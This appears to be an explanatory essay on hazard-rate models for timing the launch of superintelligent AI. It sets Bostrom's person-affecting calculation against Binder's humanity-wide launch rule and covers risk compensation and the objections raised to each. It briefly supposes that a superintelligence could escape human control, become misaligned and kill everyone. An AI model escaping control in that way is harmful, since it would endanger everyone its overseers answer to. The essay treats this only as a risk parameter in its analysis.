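# When to launch superintelligent AI: hazard-rate models of risk, delay and personal survival

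## Hazard rates and the choice of a launch date

Superintelligent AI is a hypothetical machine that would outperform the best human minds at practically every intellectual task. People who study the prospect think it might advance medicine so far that people stop dying of old age, or it might escape human control and kill everyone. A small literature in philosophy and economics is about when to launch such a system, given both possibilities. In its models, the launch is a gamble whose odds improve as safety research continues, but people keep dying of other causes during the delay.

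### Hazard rates and survival curves

The basic tool is the hazard rate, which comes from actuarial science. It is the chance per unit of time that an event such as death occurs, given that it has not occurred yet. If about 25 of every 1,000 living members of a group die each year, the yearly hazard is 2.5%. Because the rate applies only to those still alive, a constant hazard means fewer deaths each year as the group shrinks. At 2.5%, a group of 1,000 has about 607 members left after twenty years, and yearly deaths have fallen from 25 to 15.

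The survival curve comes from dividing time into very short steps, with the same small fraction of the survivors dying in each one. As the steps shrink, the share of the group still alive after t years approaches e^(-mt), where m is the annual hazard and e is about 2.718. With m at 2.5%, 78% of the group is alive after ten years, 61% after twenty and 37% after forty.

A constant hazard of m also means a life expectancy of 1/m, which is the area under that curve. Suppose a newcomer replaces each member who dies, so that the group always numbers 1,000. Each year its members live a total of 1,000 person-years and 25 of them die, which is 40 person-years per death. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) derives the hazard from life expectancy. He subtracts the median age of people now alive (a little over 30) from global life expectancy at birth (roughly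 73 years) and rounds the result to 40 years, which gives a hazard of 1/40, or 2.5% a year. This is the background mortality m0, the yearly hazard of death from all causes other than the launch. A constant hazard is a simplification, since real death rates are low in youth and climb steeply with age.

Hazards add up over time in a way that probabilities do not. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives the example of a catastrophe with a hazard of 0.01 a month. Over a year the hazards sum to 0.12, but the chance that the catastrophe happens within the year is 1 - e^(-0.12), about 11%, since it can only happen once. The gap between the cumulative hazard and the probability widens as the danger grows. A 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39, which is possible because a sum of hazards, unlike a probability, can exceed 1.

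### The heart patient

Many dangers are state risks, which build up for as long as humanity remains in a vulnerable condition. *State vs. step risk*, on the EA Forum, gives the example of an asteroid, which is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029 because the longer period contains more chances. Humanity incurs a transition risk once, by leaving the vulnerable condition, and the size of that risk does not generally depend on how long the move takes. Bostrom drew the distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he called transition risks "step" risks. The term "transition risk" comes from the philosopher Toby Ord.

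Choosing a launch date means trading state risk against transition risk. Bostrom illustrates this with a patient who has advanced coronary artery disease and can expect to live several more months without an operation. The disease poses a state risk, because a fatal cardiac event is unlikely on any given day but the daily risk accumulates and slowly rises. Bypass surgery poses a transition risk, with a much higher chance of death on the day itself, but if it succeeds she gains many years in better health. She also has to decide when to have the surgery, because a more skilful surgeon may become available later. Waiting makes sense only while the operation is getting safer faster than the disease is reducing her chances.

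Bostrom offers the surgery analogy as a correction to a rival one. Tam Hunt and Roman Yampolskiy, among others, have likened building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. A roulette player can escape the danger by putting the gun down, but a patient who refuses surgery remains in danger. The correction seems right on that point, because everyone alive today will eventually die of something, and the roulette analogy treats inaction as safe. However, the surgery analogy doesn't establish how dangerous a launch would be. It also fits humanity poorly in one respect, since the patient risks only her own life, whereas a launch would risk everyone's at once.

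How much that last difference matters depends on what one thinks is at stake when people die. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economic study of how individual death and human extinction affect people's patience, begins with the remark that "we had better not all die on the same day". It notes that people can partly hedge against their own deaths by having children, but not against extinction. On the person-affecting view, as the term is used here, outcomes are judged by the welfare of people who already exist, so the main harm from waiting is ordinary deaths, about 170,000 a day. The impersonal view also counts the welfare of possible future people. Ordinary deaths don't close off the future if each generation leaves successors, so the state risk that matters most is the chance that humanity dies out from some other cause during the wait. That hazard is normally taken to be far smaller than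 2.5% a year, which makes waiting far less harmful on this view.

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) takes only the person-affecting view. When he posted it on a discussion forum, he explained that he had planned an impersonal analysis too but set it aside because of length. He also asked readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. The curve below follows the person-affecting view as well.

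### Surviving the wait and the launch

The improving surgeon enters the mathematics as a launch risk that falls over time. Write P(t) for the probability that a launch t years from now kills everyone, and p0 for its value today. If each year of safety work removes a fraction g of whatever risk is left, then

P(t) = p0 e^(-rt), with r = -ln(1 - g).

The fraction g is the rate of safety progress, and r is the same rate in continuous form. At g = 10%, r is about 0.105, so a launch risk of 50% today becomes 45% after one year and 40.5% after two. The risk halves roughly every six and a half years and never reaches zero. The formula is simple, but little evidence supports it. Gan observes that nobody has measured how much hazard a given amount of safety research removes.

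Someone alive today has to get through both dangers. The chance of living through the wait is e^(-m0 t), the chance of then living through the launch is 1 - P(t), and the chance of both is the product:

e^(-m0 t) × (1 - P(t)).

The comparison of five possible launch dates below assumes a background mortality of 2.5%, a launch risk today of 50%, and safety progress of 10% a year. The 50% and 10% figures are illustrative rather than measured.

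| Launch | Launch risk at that date | Dies during the wait | Dies in the launch | Survives both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| After 5 years | 30% | 12% | 26% | 62% |
| After 10 years | 17% | 22% | 14% | 64% |
| After 20 years | 6% | 39% | 4% | 57% |
| After 30 years | 2% | 53% | 1% | 46% |

On these inputs, the best launch date for a person of average life expectancy is about nine years away, which gives them a 64.4% chance of surviving both dangers.

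The curve rises at first because early safety work reduces a large risk. Waiting one year raises the chance of surviving the launch from 50% to 55%, a relative gain of 10%. After subtracting background mortality of about 2.5% a year, the overall chance of survival still rises, to nearly 54%. Twenty years on, another year of work removes the same share of a much smaller risk, so the chance of surviving the launch rises only from 93.9% to 94.5%. That gain is too small to offset the 2.5% mortality, so the overall chance falls.

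The peak comes where the two effects cancel. Setting the derivative of the product to zero gives

r P(t) = m0 (1 - P(t)).

The left side is the rate at which the launch risk is falling. The right side is the rate at which background mortality reduces the chance of survival. Solving for P gives m0/(m0 + r), which is about 19% here. This is the risk threshold, p*, the launch risk at which further waiting stops improving the chance of survival. The launch risk takes 9.1 years to fall from 50% to this threshold, and the optimal launch date, t*, is when it gets there.

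The chance of survival changes little around the best launch date. It stays above 62%, within about two and a half points of the maximum, for any launch between 5 and 14 years from now. It falls more steeply for dates further from the best one, and waiting 27 years is worse than launching at once. So even someone who accepted every input would have reason to prefer a wait of roughly a decade to no wait or a very long one, but hardly any reason to care whether the launch came in year eight or year eleven.

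The calculation measures only whether a person survives the launch, so someone who lives another 25 good years and dies before it counts the same as someone killed by a launch tomorrow. Bostrom's formula instead adds up expected years of life, including those before the launch. With the same inputs, it puts the optimal date at 9.4 years, so counting only survival changes the result little as long as lives after a successful launch are very long.

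The earlier pseudonymous forum post *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk* simulated the future of an American born in 2001. It used US actuarial tables for ordinary deaths and a forecast from the prediction site Metaculus, with a median of 2034, for the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI with the full range of human abilities). The simulated person died before AGI in 10% of runs, died because of AGI in 35%, and lived to see a cure for ageing in 43%. In the rest, the person survived AGI but still died, nearly always because no cure for ageing came. The worked curve leaves out this last outcome.

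Like the table above, the post describes delay as moving some probability from dying in the launch to surviving it, and some from living until the launch to dying beforehand. It argues that working on safety, or simply living healthily, is a much better choice than acceleration, even for most purely selfish people. In the model, safety work raises g and healthy living lowers m0, and each improves a person's odds at any launch date after today.

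A lower m0 also changes the best launch date. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to a chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book, summarises his view that the person-affecting perspective favours speed, since present people are likely to die within the century unless advanced technology saves them. The guide adds that once society has even a modest chance of greatly extending life by other means, people who hold this view should fear existential risk again, because they have more to lose and less need to rush. This matches the formula, in which lowering background mortality from 2.5% to 1% a year, with everything else unchanged, moves the best date from 9 years away to about 17.

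### A launch that is not a single event

All of this assumes that somebody launches superintelligence at a single moment. Bostrom concedes that it may instead arrive through a gradual series of advances, deployments and integrations into the economy. He uses a discrete launch because it makes the structure of the problem easier to see, and he expects the main considerations to carry over to messier cases.

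The single-launch model is a mostly reasonable simplification, but it hides part of the risk of waiting. It puts all the danger from AI in the transition and attributes all the state risk to other causes. Gan gives AI both kinds of danger. Each month with a capable model in use adds some state hazard, and each advance to a stronger model adds some step hazard. Going slower spreads the same advances over more months, which adds state hazard without reducing step hazard, unless safety research makes good use of the extra time. Halting the advances stops the step hazard during the halt, but the models already in use remain dangerous. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses the same two hazards and assumes that the state hazard declines during a pause as safety knowledge grows. In its baseline, development at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, split equally between the two hazards,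 and three quarters of the total hazard falls in the last three months before AI surpasses the top human experts. These figures are assumptions, and Gan traces the 75% to a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

The omitted hazard could matter a great deal. The AI Futures Project has proposed capping the existential risk from each frontier company, with 1% a month as its example. That comes to a hazard of 0.12 a year, nearly five times the background mortality in the worked curve. If systems already in use posed a hazard at that level throughout the wait, the risk threshold would rise from 19% to 58%. This is above the example's initial launch risk of 50%, so even a day's wait would not be worthwhile. The assumption is pessimistic, since safety work during the wait ought to make those systems less dangerous too. Still, a nine-year wait is much harder to justify if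 it begins once such systems are running than if it begins before they exist.

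## The case for launching early: the life expectancy of people alive today

In a working paper released in February 2026, Bostrom asks whether launching superintelligent AI or banning it would give people alive today more years of life. Parts of the AI safety movement were calling for a ban at the time. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares urge nations to prohibit advanced AI worldwide because they think launching it would almost certainly kill everyone. Others would stop AI indefinitely over a 1-in-10 chance of annihilation. Bostrom replies that everyone alive today will also die if nobody builds it, most of them within a few decades.

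### Launch now or never

Bostrom's first model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. If humanity never launches it, the average person has 40 years left. If humanity does and the launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine will hold everyone's death rate at the level of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. That corresponds to a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years.

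Suppose the launch kills everyone with probability x. Launching then gives an expected (1 - x) × 1,400 years, and never launching gives 40. The launch comes out ahead whenever

x < 1 - 40/1,400, or about 97%.

If superintelligence carries a 97% risk of killing everyone, a person has a 3% chance of living 1,400 years. That gives a life expectancy of 42 years, slightly more than the 40 expected without superintelligence. Bostrom calls the inputs conservative because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections, or let people live on as computer emulations of their brains.

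The general version replaces the two lifespans with hazards and lets life after the launch be better or worse than life before it. Never launching is worth q0/m0, the quality of present life times its expected length. Launching is worth (1 - x) × q1/m1. The break-even risk is therefore

1 - (q0 m1)/(q1 m0).

If life after the launch were twice as good as life now, this figure would rise from 97.1% to 98.6%. The increase is small because the length of life after the launch already brings the figure close to 100%.

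Quality of life matters much more if superintelligence extends life only modestly. In one of Bostrom's cases, ageing continues and people gain only 20 years, so they can expect 60 instead of 40. The break-even risk is then 33%, or 67% if all 60 years are twice as good. A one-in-three chance of killing everyone is still far above what most people would call tolerable, but the drop from 97% shows how much that figure depends on the assumed cure for ageing.

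In this model, x is the chance of human extinction. Bostrom thinks the tolerable chance of launching a *misaligned* superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with ours, could be even higher, plausibly up to 100%, because such a system might not kill everybody.

The result counts against a permanent ban, which few people defend. Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares, whose proposed treaty has no end date, seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. A useful argument against their position would compare launching now with launching later.

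### Adding a date

Bostrom's timing model uses the falling launch risk introduced above, P(t) = p0 e^(-rt), and adds up the years a person can expect to live if the launch comes t years from now. Those years come in two parts. The first is the time lived before the launch, which is the area under the ordinary survival curve up to t. The second is the 1/m1 years that follow a successful launch, multiplied by the chance of living to see one:

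E(t) = (1 - e^(-m0 t))/m0 + e^(-m0 t) × (1 - P(t)) × 1/m1.

To find the best date, differentiate. The launch risk falls at the rate rP(t), so the product rule gives

E'(t) = e^(-m0 t) × [1 + rP(t)/m1 - m0(1 - P(t))/m1].

The bracket adds up the gains and losses from waiting one more year, for someone still alive at that point. The 1 is the year the person lives while waiting. The second term is the gain from a safer launch, and the third is the loss from the chance of dying before launch.

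With a launch risk of 50% today and safety progress of 10% a year, as in the earlier table, waiting initially adds about 75 years of expected life per year of delay (1 from the year itself and 74 from added safety) and subtracts 17.5, so it is well worth it. Twenty years later, waiting adds only 10 years per year of delay and subtracts 33.

The best date lies in between, where the bracket equals zero. Multiplying through by m1 and solving for P gives the risk threshold:

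p* = (m0 - m1)/(m0 + r).

This is nearly the threshold derived earlier from survival alone, m0/(m0 + r). The extra m1 in the numerator is the credit for the year lived while waiting, and it makes the threshold slightly stricter. The optimal date is when the launch risk has fallen from p0 to p*:

t* = (1/r) ln(p0/p*).

If today's risk is already at or below p*, the best date is now.

m0 is 0.025, m1 is 0.0007 and r is 0.105, so the threshold is 0.0243/0.1304, or 18.6%. Today's risk is 2.68 times the threshold. Dividing the natural logarithm of 2.68, which is 0.987, by r gives a wait of 9.4 years. Launching today would give an expected 700 years of life, half of 1,400. Waiting that long raises this to about 910 years, only 8 of which come before the launch.

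Setting r to zero gives the launch-or-never model. Without safety progress, waiting has no benefit, and the threshold is 1 - m1/m0, the same 97% as before. Any progress lowers the threshold, and progress of 10% a year lowers it to about 19%.

Even the lower threshold is startlingly high. Someone who thinks a launch today has a 15% chance of killing everyone, and expects safety work to remove a tenth of the risk each year, should by this reckoning want to launch immediately. Binder had already remarked in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) that selfish actors who value their own survival should take bigger gambles than humanity as a whole should.

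If the model recommends a three-year delay today, running it again next year for the people alive then will give a two-year delay, as long as safety work has continued in the meantime. One reader of Bostrom's forum post suspected that the second run would give three years again, so that the launch date would never arrive. But the threshold depends only on the two mortality hazards and the rate of progress, and after another year of safety work the launch risk will be a year closer to it.

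### Why fast and slow progress both favour an early launch

Faster safety research achieves more each year, but it justifies a longer wait over only part of the range, because a higher r has two opposing effects. It lowers the threshold, which lengthens the wait, and it brings the risk down to any given threshold sooner, which shortens the wait. The table shows the results for a person who faces a launch risk of 95% today and waits until the best date.

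| Risk removed per year | Best wait | Launch risk then | Dies during the wait | Dies in the launch | Survives both | Expected life-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 17 years | 93% | 35% | 61% | 4% | 74 |
| 1% | 31 years | 69% | 54% | 32% | 14% | 218 |
| 10% | 15 years | 19% | 32% | 13% | 55% | 787 |
| 50% | 5 years | 3% | 11% | 3% | 86% | 1,204 |

An immediate launch would give this person 70 expected years, a 5% chance of 1,400.

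If safety work cuts the risk by 50% a year, the risk falls from 95% to about 3% in under five years. Waiting another year can then remove at most 3 percentage points of risk, while the person faces a 2.5% chance of dying from ordinary causes, so they may as well launch.

At 1% a year the wait is long because the chance of surviving a launch starts at only 5%. The first year of work raises it to nearly 6%, a relative improvement of 19%, while the person has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year. By year 31 the chance of surviving a launch has reached 31%. Another year would improve it by only about 2% in relative terms, which is less than the chance of dying in that year, so waiting longer no longer improves the person's overall chance of survival.

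If the launch risk starts at 50% instead, with progress still at 1% a year, the formula implies launching at once. A year's work would raise the chance of surviving from 50% to 50.5%, a relative gain of 1%, which is less than the year's mortality.

With an initial launch risk of 95%, the best wait is longest, at about 32 years, when safety work removes around 0.6% of the risk annually. At slower rates, waiting reduces the risk so little that the best launch date is earlier. At 0.1% a year, the best wait is 17 years, and it adds only 4 expected years of life to the 70 expected from launching immediately.

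Bostrom is right that both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch, but the launch date alone doesn't show how dangerous the launch is. If progress is fast, an early launch is fairly safe. If progress is very slow, launching early is a desperate choice that a person makes only because safety will hardly improve before they die.

The next table gives the best wait in years, calculated from the formula for t*, for a wider range of cases. The column headings, from 5% to 99%, are the risk of launching today.

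| Risk removed per year | Threshold p* | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | now | now | now | now | now | never |
| 0.1% | 93.4% | now | now | now | now | 16.9 | 58.1 |
| 1% | 69.3% | now | now | now | 14.3 | **31.4** | 35.5 |
| 10% | 18.6% | now | 0.7 | 9.4 | 13.8 | 15.5 | 15.9 |
| 50% | 3.4% | 0.6 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| 90% | 1.0% | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
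| 99% | 0.5% | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Bostrom's paper has a grid of the same cases, plus a column for a launch risk of 1%, where launching immediately is best in every row but the last. The table above differs from his grid in one cell, shown in bold. For a launch risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, the grid in Bostrom's forum post has 14.3 years, which is the correct value for the neighbouring 80% cell. A reader who had recoded the model noticed the discrepancy and put the correct value at about 31.4 years. The formula confirms this and reproduces the other 48 cells.

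The mistake looks like a copying error and doesn't affect the theory, but it obscures the pattern Bostrom describes, that slow-to-intermediate progress produces the longest delays. With the error, the waits in the 95% column are 17, 14, 15 and 5 years as the rate of progress rises from 0.1% to 50%. The corrected waits are 17, 31, 15 and 5 years, which show the pattern clearly.

Bostrom concludes from the grid that the best delay is typically a single-digit number of years unless the risk is very high and progress is slow. This summary slightly favors early launch, because even at 10% a year, which he calls "moderate" progress, the best delay is nearly 14 years if today's risk is 80%. His later models add discounting and risk aversion.

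### Is the figure of 1,400 years arbitrary?

Another reader of the forum post complained that Bostrom could just as well have assumed a million years or a billion, and that either figure would make an immediate launch optimal in all but extreme cases. Bostrom agreed that he had picked 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily. He wanted only to illustrate that life expectancy can rise despite high AI risk, because he had seen opponents of AI claim or insinuate the opposite. He added that in his fuller models, which discount the future and give diminishing weight to extra years, an immediate launch is not always optimal, even with lifespans of a billion years.

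He conceded more than he needed to, because longer lives barely change the best launch date in the timing model above, which has no discounting. As life after the launch grows without limit, m1 shrinks to zero and the threshold rises only to m0/(m0 + r). In the worked example, replacing 1,400 years with a million moves the threshold from 18.6% to 19.2% and the best date from 9.4 years away to 9.1. A longer life after launch makes surviving the launch more valuable, but it makes a botched launch worse in the same proportion, so the two effects almost cancel. The reader's complaint is fair against the launch-or-never model, in which a billion-year lifespan would push the break-even risk almost to 100%.

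The best launch date is later if people would live for less time after a successful launch. In the worked example, it would be 11 years away if they could expect 200 years of life after launch, 14 years away if they could expect 100, and nearly 20 years away if they could expect 60. By that last date, the launch risk would be about 6%. If people could expect only 60 years, launching today would be worse than never launching, with 30 expected years of life instead of 40. The case for launching early therefore depends on people living for a few centuries after a successful launch, though living even longer would make little difference to it.

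The 1,400-year figure is an average over everyone alive, so it also depends on the treatment being widely shared. Another reader questioned why everyone would get it, since wealth, nationality or slow distribution could easily keep people from it. If the therapies reached only 10% of people and the rest kept their 40 years, the average would be 176 years and the break-even risk would fall to 77%. If they reached 1%, the average would be 54 years, the break-even risk would be 25%, and the best launch date in the worked example would be about 22 years away. Bostrom acknowledges that the citizens of a leading country might gain more than others, but leaves the question out of his paper. This seems a more serious problem for his figure than the charge that he chose it arbitrarily, because the model's conclusion is about people alive today in general, and a launch could leave most of them without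 the treatment even if it killed no one.

### What a 97% break-even risk means

The launch-or-never model also has only two outcomes, a very long life or a quick death. A reader of the forum post objected that a superintelligence controlled by a few powerful people might keep everyone else alive in inescapable servitude. The model can include this outcome as a probability s of living 1,400 years that are as bad as ordinary life is good. Each such outcome takes the place of a good one and cancels out another, so the condition for launching becomes x + 2s < 97%. A 20% chance of lasting servitude would lower the tolerable risk of extinction to 57%. Nobody has a reliable estimate of s, but leaving it out sets it to zero, which favours launching.

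The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, is appalled that the best launch date can be "now" even when the launch risk is 95%. In the grid above, this happens when safety work achieves nothing. Launching gives 70 expected years and never launching gives 40, but launching also carries a 95% chance that everyone dies immediately. An average is a poor guide to a one-time gamble with such a high chance of losing. Haggstrom suspects that ordinary people, if offered a thousand years of life in exchange for a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030, would think the question mad. He has no survey to back this up, but Bostrom himself accepts that few people would flip a coin between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying on the spot.

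Haggstrom also faults Bostrom for ignoring consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches. Bostrom answered a similar complaint on the forum by comparing his analysis to advice for a patient, who presumably still makes the final decision about surgery. That is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but there is no procedure for asking billions of people whether they agree to a launch.

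The most searching objection came from the reader who found the error in the grid. It starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the launch risk could stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies, as well as for the chance that everyone does. On that reading, the model makes no distinction between two deals:

- With a 97% chance, everyone dies. Otherwise, everyone lives for 1,400 years.
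- For certain, 97% of people die, and the remaining 3% live for 1,400 years.

Most people would find the second deal monstrous. But the reader argued that the first is worse for anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's future, because the survivors in the second can have children and rebuild. So anyone who rejects the second deal should also reject the first. Choosing the 3% at random, so that everyone faces the same odds, doesn't make the second deal acceptable either.

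Bostrom gave two answers. First, he meant to show only that a launch raises life expectancy at risks up to 97%, not that such a risk is "acceptable". The simple model leaves out a good deal, including how benefits are distributed, which is why he built others. Second, he thought the two deals might differ morally even if their expected results match. Killing a random part of the population may not be the same as letting technology advance. The lottery would also leave some people with vastly more life than others, which matters to those who care about equal outcomes as well as equal chances.

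The first answer is right about the arithmetic, but it fits poorly with his abstract, where he writes that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting". The objection also applies to the other models. As the reader pointed out, each of them leaves some launch risk at the best date, and one can restate that risk as a share of humanity killed. With a risk of 50% today and progress of 5% a year, the best launch date in the undiscounted model comes while the risk is still 32%, for an expected 774 years of life. Restated this way, a launch at that date would kill about a third of humanity to give the rest long lives.

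The second answer is stronger where it distinguishes killing from allowing death. Many people would refuse to shoot one person in a hundred but would allow a technology that carried a 1% risk of death for everyone. But launching the AI knowingly imposes a risk on people who have not agreed to it, so the moral difference is smaller than Bostrom suggests. His appeal to equality is weak because a failed gamble makes people equal only by killing everyone.

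The objection doesn't refute the 97% figure as a statement about life expectancy. On a strictly person-affecting view that counts only expected years, the two deals are equal, and someone who holds that view could accept the comparison and disagree about what it proves. But hardly anyone equates the death of 97% of humanity with a 97% chance of extinction, and only the first is certain to leave survivors. Anyone who cares whether humanity survives needs a lower risk threshold than this model can produce.

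## The case for waiting until the risk is very small: humanity's survival

On the impersonal view, a failed launch is a far greater loss than the deaths of the eight billion people now alive, because nobody else will ever be born. Bostrom (2003) estimated in *Astronomical Waste* how many lives the future might hold. He put the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, at ten trillion, and supposed that each could support ten billion people. On those figures, every second of delay in settling the supercluster loses over ten trillion potential lives. If computers powered by the stars could run simulated human minds, the loss would be about 10^29 potential lives a second.

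That looks like an argument for haste, but Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas any delay we could realistically cause would last for years or decades. Delay loses a sliver of the future and extinction loses all of it. He reckoned that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. (By existential risk he means the risk of a disaster that wipes out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtails its potential.)

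The figure is easy to reconstruct. If the future would last a billion years, raising the chance of reaching it from 50% to 51% would make up for losing its first 19 million years, because 51% of the remaining 981 million is slightly more than 50% of the full billion. A longer future would justify a longer delay. Bostrom therefore advised utilitarians to make reducing existential risk their "priority number one, two, three and four".

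The argument depends on humanity being safe for a very long time once it gets through the dangerous period. If humanity instead faced a 0.1% chance of extinction every year from then on, it could expect to last only another 1,000 years, and raising its chance of getting through by one percentage point would add ten years to its expected future instead of ten million.

Bostrom's 2003 paper also considered utilitarians who hold a person-affecting view. For them, if nobody alive today will live to enjoy the settled galaxies, the loss from extinction is about 40 years of life for each existing person. Bostrom compared that loss to ongoing tragedies such as poverty and disease, so preventing it would be very important but not overriding. But he thought it unwarranted to put the chance of a breakthrough in life extension within our lifetimes below about 1%. If such a breakthrough might let existing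 people live for perhaps billions of years, these utilitarians have to weigh the danger of a catastrophe against the danger that people die of old age first. He said this should lead them to emphasise speed. The 2003 paper therefore already outlined the argument of his 2026 paper, as well as the argument for almost unlimited patience.

### Binder's launch rule

*Astronomical Waste* gives no launch date. Binder's 2021 model does, and it needs only one new quantity, the background extinction rate δ. This is the yearly hazard that humanity dies out from something other than the launch, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. In the model, a successful launch gives humanity an aligned superintelligence that protects it from then on, and a failed one causes its extinction. Binder ignores how pleasant the wait is and how good the eventual future might be, and maximises the chance that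 humanity survives both the wait and the launch:

e^(-δt) × (1 - P(t)).

This is the formula for personal survival with δ in place of m0, so the same steps lead to the best launch date. Waiting helps as long as

rP(t)/(1 - P(t)) > δ.

The left side is the relative gain in safety, the proportion by which a year's work raises the chance of a successful launch. Humanity should launch when that gain has fallen to the background extinction rate. With a launch risk of 50% and safety progress of 10% a year, the gain is about 10%. If the background extinction rate is 0.1% a year, one of the values Binder tries, the gain from waiting a year is a hundred times the loss, so it is much too early to launch.

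Solving for the launch risk at which the two are equal gives the risk threshold:

p* = δ/(δ + r).

At these rates the threshold is 0.001/0.1064, or about 1%. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. For example, if safety work removed only 3% of the risk each year, the threshold would be about 3%.

The personal threshold, m0/(m0 + r), differs from humanity's only in the hazard, m0. A person has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, while humanity is assumed to have a 0.1% annual chance of dying out. This difference lowers the threshold from 19% to 1%. Someone could therefore fully accept how Bostrom models safety progress and still reject his launch dates.

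Binder's threshold also depends on how much protection a successful launch would provide. If the aim is to maximise humanity's expected survival time, and a hazard δ1 would remain after a successful launch, the threshold is (δ - δ1)/(δ + r), derived as in the life-expectancy model. A superintelligence that halved the other dangers would justify a launch risk of about 0.5%, but if it left them unchanged it would justify no risk, even if it cured many diseases.

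Even so, the rule never supports waiting for ever. With a constant extinction rate, humanity eventually dies out, so any chance of a successful launch is better than none. The wait also has an upper limit. Launching today succeeds with probability 1 - p0, and launching at time t succeeds with probability at most e^(-δt), the chance that humanity still exists then. Waiting until t is therefore worthwhile only if e^(-δt) is at least 1 - p0. With a launch risk of 50% today and an extinction rate of 0.1% a year, the limit is 693 years, however safety research progresses.

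### Nine years or thirty-eight

If the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, it reaches humanity's threshold after about 38 years and the personal one after nine. The table shows both survival chances for several launch dates.

| Launch | Launch risk at that date | Humanity dies out during the wait | Humanity survives both | A person alive today survives both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
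| After 9 years | 19% | 0.9% | 80% | 64% |
| After 20 years | 6% | 2.0% | 92% | 57% |
| After 38 years | 0.9% | 3.7% | 95% | 38% |
| After 100 years | under 0.01% | 9.5% | 90% | 8% |

The extra 29 years raise humanity's chance of survival from 80% to 95%. But at a constant hazard of 2.5%, about 61% of those alive today, or 5 billion people, would be dead after 38 years, compared with 20%, or 1.7 billion, after nine. These figures are too high, because few of today's young people will die in the next few decades. At the present rate of 170,000 deaths a day, the totals would be 2.4 billion and 0.6 billion, though that rate will rise as the population ages. So during the extra years, roughly two to three billion people would die whom a successful launch after nine years might have saved.

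Nobody who accepts the reasoning of *Astronomical Waste* could agree to the compromise of launching after 20 years, though it looks attractive on these numbers. It gives humanity a chance within about three and a half percentage points of its best, and an existing person a chance within about seven and a half points of theirs. But if a gain of one percentage point is worth ten million years of delay, a gain of three points certainly justifies waiting another 18 years.

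When safety progress is slower, the best launch dates for an individual and for humanity are further apart. If progress is 1% a year and the launch risk is 50%, an individual should want to launch immediately, but humanity should wait 170 years, by which time everyone now alive will have died. The two dates coincide again only when progress is as slow as 0.1% a year, the same as the background extinction rate, and launching immediately is then best for both.

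The best wait is also fairly sensitive to the assumed background extinction rate. With the launch risk again starting at 50% and falling by 10% a year, the best wait is 17 years at an extinction rate of 1% a year and about 60 years at 0.01%. Someone who takes the impersonal view and greatly fears nuclear war or engineered pandemics may therefore favor an earlier launch than someone who takes the same view but thinks the world without superintelligence is fairly safe.

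### How a safety technique can raise the risk

When the launch risk is between 1% and 19%, launching is a good gamble for a developer who cares only about personal survival but a bad one for humanity. Binder points out that safety research can backfire as a result. If researchers publish a technique that lowers the risk from above 19% to within this range, a developer who was holding back may launch. This is risk compensation, in which people respond to better protection by taking more risk, as some drivers may in safer cars.

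The same applies to any actor that has more to fear from the status quo than humanity does. Binder gives the example of a government that feels threatened by nuclear war. If it thinks its own chance of destruction is 1% a year, its threshold at 10% safety progress is about 9%, well above the 1% threshold that would be right for humanity.

The effect raises total risk only if one further condition holds. Suppose a self-interested developer faces a launch risk of 50% and plans to wait nine years for it to fall to 19%. A new technique then cuts the current risk by a third, to 33%. The developer now waits only five years and still launches at 19%. The earlier launch avoids four years of ordinary deaths but is no safer.

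The technique makes things worse only if something useful was likely enough to happen in the lost time. Suppose the launch risk is 25% and the developer would wait two and a half years for it to fall to 19%. If the technique immediately cuts the risk by a third, the developer launches now, at a risk of 17%. That is an improvement if the developer would otherwise have launched at 19%. But during those two and a half years, a government or an international body might have taken control and waited until the risk was 1%. Humanity's total risk of extinction, including the risk of the wait, would then have been about 4%. If the chance of such a takeover was more than about 18%, publishing the technique increased the overall danger.

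Some safety work avoids this problem. A discovery that speeds up all later research gives the developer a reason to wait for a safer launch, because each additional year achieves more. Doubling the rate of progress from 10% to 20% a year would lower the self-interested threshold from 19% to 10%.

*Notes on risk compensation*, a forum post that works through the general theory with an AI lab as its example, leaves open whether the effect is large or small in AI. It can be large only if concern about risk restrains developers. If a lab would launch at any level of risk, better safety techniques help without making it less cautious.

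### A ban of unlimited duration

Yudkowsky and Soares would stop development altogether, but in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that they dream of wonderful transhumanist futures and would think it a great tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence. They call "now or never" a false dichotomy. In their view, humanity can either rush ahead and kill everyone or take the time to do the job properly.

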